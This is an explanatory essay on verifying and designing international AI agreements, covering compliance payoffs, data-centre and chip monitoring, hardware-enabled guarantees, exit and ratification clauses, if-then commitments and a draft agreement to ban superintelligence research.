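In an example with invented numbers, state B could secretly build a weapon and state A would inspect. An agreement saves the two states a combined 10 compared with an arms race. In each period, a secret programme would cost B 1 and have a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 50 to B, so cheating is worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. B loses its share of the savings if A discovers the programme, either during the work or when the weapon appears. B therefore complies only if its share, multiplied by the chance of discovery, is at least 4.

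| Chance that A detects unfinished work | Share B needs to stay honest | Left for A |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.0 | Nothing, so no agreement |
| 40% | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 5.6 |

A keeps to the agreement only if its share is worth more than the advantage its inspectors' findings would give it in a conflict. The agreement can hold if inspections have a 70 percent detection rate and reveal secrets worth 3 to A. If the secrets are worth 7, A would do better to exploit them even if detection were perfect, because its share would be too small.

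Iraq's behaviour after the 1991 Gulf War fits this account. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to confirm that Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would expose its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which Coe and Vaynman say spies could monitor reliably. This claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty.

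Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself, but the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where these exposed little sensitive information. Changes of leader and social unrest can also create opportunities for arms control, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### Checking AI data centres

A treaty on AI chips would restrict something the civilian economy needs, because the chips that could train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma states face when they want to curb a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

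Large data centres are fairly easy to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses about as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect its transmission lines and waste heat.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors would want to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, ideally without seeing the developer's code or data. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states may find ways to subvert such monitoring, or may distrust it even if it works. They would then have to show each other everything their chips were doing, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they were off. Switching them off would protect secrets but lose the income from models that were already safe to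 use.

Software could do some of the inspectors' work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses automated reviews that would confirm that a developer had used only permitted algorithms, while keeping its code private. A state could still develop new algorithms in a small secret data centre and train models there, but the reviews would keep those algorithms out of the largest data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines how to check what enters and leaves a group of AI chips when the two sides have no processor they both trust.

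Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a race to build it risks war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy, so a state that understood these risks would prefer joint restraint even to racing alone. In the earlier example of two racing states, these risks might cut the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 2, below the 3 that each gets from joint restraint. Each state would then race only if it expected the other to, and reliable verification could be enough to keep both from racing.

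They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems doubtful while companies develop their most capable models as commercial products, on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers.

### Chips that can prove what they did

Hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed way to prove compliance without exposing secrets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that would each carry a separate security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could confirm, for example, that no training run had exceeded an agreed size, and a rival could verify this without reading the developer's code.

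Both sides would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a rival might suspect that the processor had been weakened in a similar way. The two sides could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results.

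Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they closely tested one in every thousand finished devices, and the tests never missed a fault, they would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and about a 10 percent chance of detecting a batch of 100. That rate of testing might deter a state that needed thousands of chips for a secret training run, but a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model.

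Existing chips lack the mechanism, so governments would have to track or replace them. Some rules are also hard to write into a chip. A processor can count computing operations, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that it could detect whether a drone was dropping packages or bombs.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, rank customs and financial records as the most feasible of four verification methods and hardware-based checks as the least, with inspections and satellite monitoring in between. Such records can show where chips went but little about how they were used, so an early treaty would probably have to limit things that states can check from outside, such as the number of large data centres.

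### What an exit clause gives and takes away

A government may accept a treaty more readily if it can leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no exit clause can generally leave only if all the parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only within narrow limits.

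*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set criteria for ending the treaty entirely. The treaties mainly specify how a single state can leave.

| Treaty | Notice a party must give | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, after a fixed term of about 14 years | Japan; its notice ended the treaty for everyone |
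| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| START, 1991 | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Twelve months, or longer if the party is at war | Nobody |

Many arms treaties let a party leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. This restrains a state less than it seems to, because the state itself decides whether the condition is met. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility, but many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal.

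Finke imagines an AI treaty among NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. He recommends letting a party leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occur. He worries that a country outside the treaty could obtain enough chips to match the leaders and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of such a data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice when building began could respond by the time it opened. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements.

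A short notice period also helps a member that wants to race. Suppose a member prepares during its notice period and exceeds the cap on the day it leaves, while the others need six months to restart their programmes. The table compares that member's head start with the head start of an outsider that takes four months to build, if members have to wait out their notice.

| Notice period | Head start for a departing member | Head start for an outsider |
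|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | None |
| 4 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | None | 8 months |

No single notice period handles both dangers well. Drafters could set a short period for withdrawals made after inspectors confirm that an outsider is about to pass the cap, and a longer one for all other withdrawals. Easy exit also makes a state's promise less credible, because leaving lawfully usually damages its reputation less than breaking the rules would.

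Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prevent a sudden exit. If security processors accepted new rules only when most or all parties had signed them, a state that renounced the treaty could not immediately free its existing chips from the old rules. It would have to manufacture new ones, which would give others time to react. But a state that secretly broke the mechanism and then vetoed any repair could escape the rules while its rivals remained bound.

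The other way out is for the treaty to end. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would recommend when members could safely relax the cap. If members could not agree on its recommendations, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A fixed term reassures a government that it is not giving up AI development forever, but developers who expected the cap to expire could spend the last year preparing to race.

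### Duties that wait for a rival

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them, which can also protect a country that joins before its rival. Suppose a cap on training takes effect 90 days after both the United States and China have ratified it. If the United States ratified on 1 March 2028 and China on 1 June 2029, the cap would bind both from 30 August 2029. Until then, the United States could train models as before, and if China never ratified, the cap would never take effect.

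The next table shows yearly payoffs to the United States, using the figures from the earlier race and assuming both countries obey a cap once it binds them.

| American choice | China ratifies | China does not ratify |
|---|---|---|
| Ratify a cap that binds each country at once | 3 | 0 |
| Ratify a cap that waits for both | 3 | 1 |
| Do not ratify the cap that waits for both | 1 | 1 |

If the cap takes effect only once both the United States and China have ratified it, neither country loses anything by ratifying first, and each gains if the other follows. The clause that sets this condition should also lift the cap if either country later withdraws, because the other would otherwise be restrained alone.

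This kind of condition gives both countries a veto, and neither has a strong reason to hurry. The nuclear test ban treaty shows how long ratification requirements can delay a treaty's entry into force. Requiring only two ratifications makes a long delay less likely, but a treaty that left out every other developer might not contain the danger for long.

### Duties that wait for a danger

Governments that doubt AI will become dangerous soon might still accept a duty that begins only if it does. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls such promises if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay development or release until they are.

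In the primer's main example, the trigger is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get advice on such weapons from it, and would have to store its weights where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it. People who expect the danger soon would get protection, while people who think it will never come would expect to pay for little more than testing.

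The trigger is difficult to test. Testers can't ask volunteers to build and release a real weapon, so they rely on safer laboratory tasks or written questions. A model may also do better with different prompts or tools than it did in the test. The primer therefore suggests setting the trigger at the point where a model seems close to the dangerous capability.

Company policies already use this structure, but the companies can rewrite them. The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would move the decision to governments. Safety institutes would set a threshold of training computation and examine the inner workings of models above it. Accredited private auditors could check the developers' security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure development paused.

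Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would be effective only if the United States and China joined, but they set no ratification threshold. A clause like the one in the two-country example could fill that gap. Another weakness is that an institute may be able to examine secret details only for models built in its own country. Other governments would have to trust its verdict, which would be difficult if the institute could not publish, as the American centre currently cannot.

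### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States published a far stricter draft in November 2025. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training for several existing models had already exceeded the higher limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

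| | Conditional treaty | Finke's proposal | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When limits apply | When institutes find unacceptable risk | At once, with later increases in the cap | At once |
| Duration | Not specified | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Exit | Not specified | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice and surrender of large groups of chips |

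The exit clause in the draft agreement offers little reassurance to a government that fears being trapped. A departing state would have to hand over or disable its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could sabotage its work or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. These terms make leaving to join a race almost pointless, but they also give a cautious government a strong reason not to sign.

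The inspection rules would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after a council made up initially of the United States and China had unanimously approved the inspection. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, which makes the rules weaker than the 24-hour deadline suggests. Both could still use their own intelligence agencies, and whistleblowers could report violations and claim asylum abroad.

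Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement and outline a gradual path towards it. The United States and China would begin with declarations and limited transparency, then set up secure communications and tell each other about large training runs. The incident channel the two countries agreed in September 2026 would fit that second stage. Binding limits would come only after they had tested ways to verify compliance.

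### Objections to a strict limit

Secret projects are a serious problem for any cap. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden group of chips poses little threat at first. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about six days.

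This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so intelligence agencies could watch many of them. They admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could escape notice while working on a different approach to AI. The agreement would make a large secret project much harder to run, but governments could never rule out a small one.

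A cap would also mean giving up some of AI's benefits. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, and officials could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. More capable general models would be delayed, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies that loss. A government that thought the risk was far lower, or expected a quick solution, would have reason to prefer Finke's temporary cap or the conditional treaty.

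Some critics fear that the agreement would concentrate power. Officials would track chips and researchers, and the United States and China could amend the rules without the consent of other members. Scher and colleagues reply that a race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman similarly expect a rushed, secret project to undermine democratic checks. These are good reasons to fear a race, but they do not make the two-country council safe. Giving other countries a vote on amendments would limit the council's power, but it would also make the rules slower to adapt to new technology.
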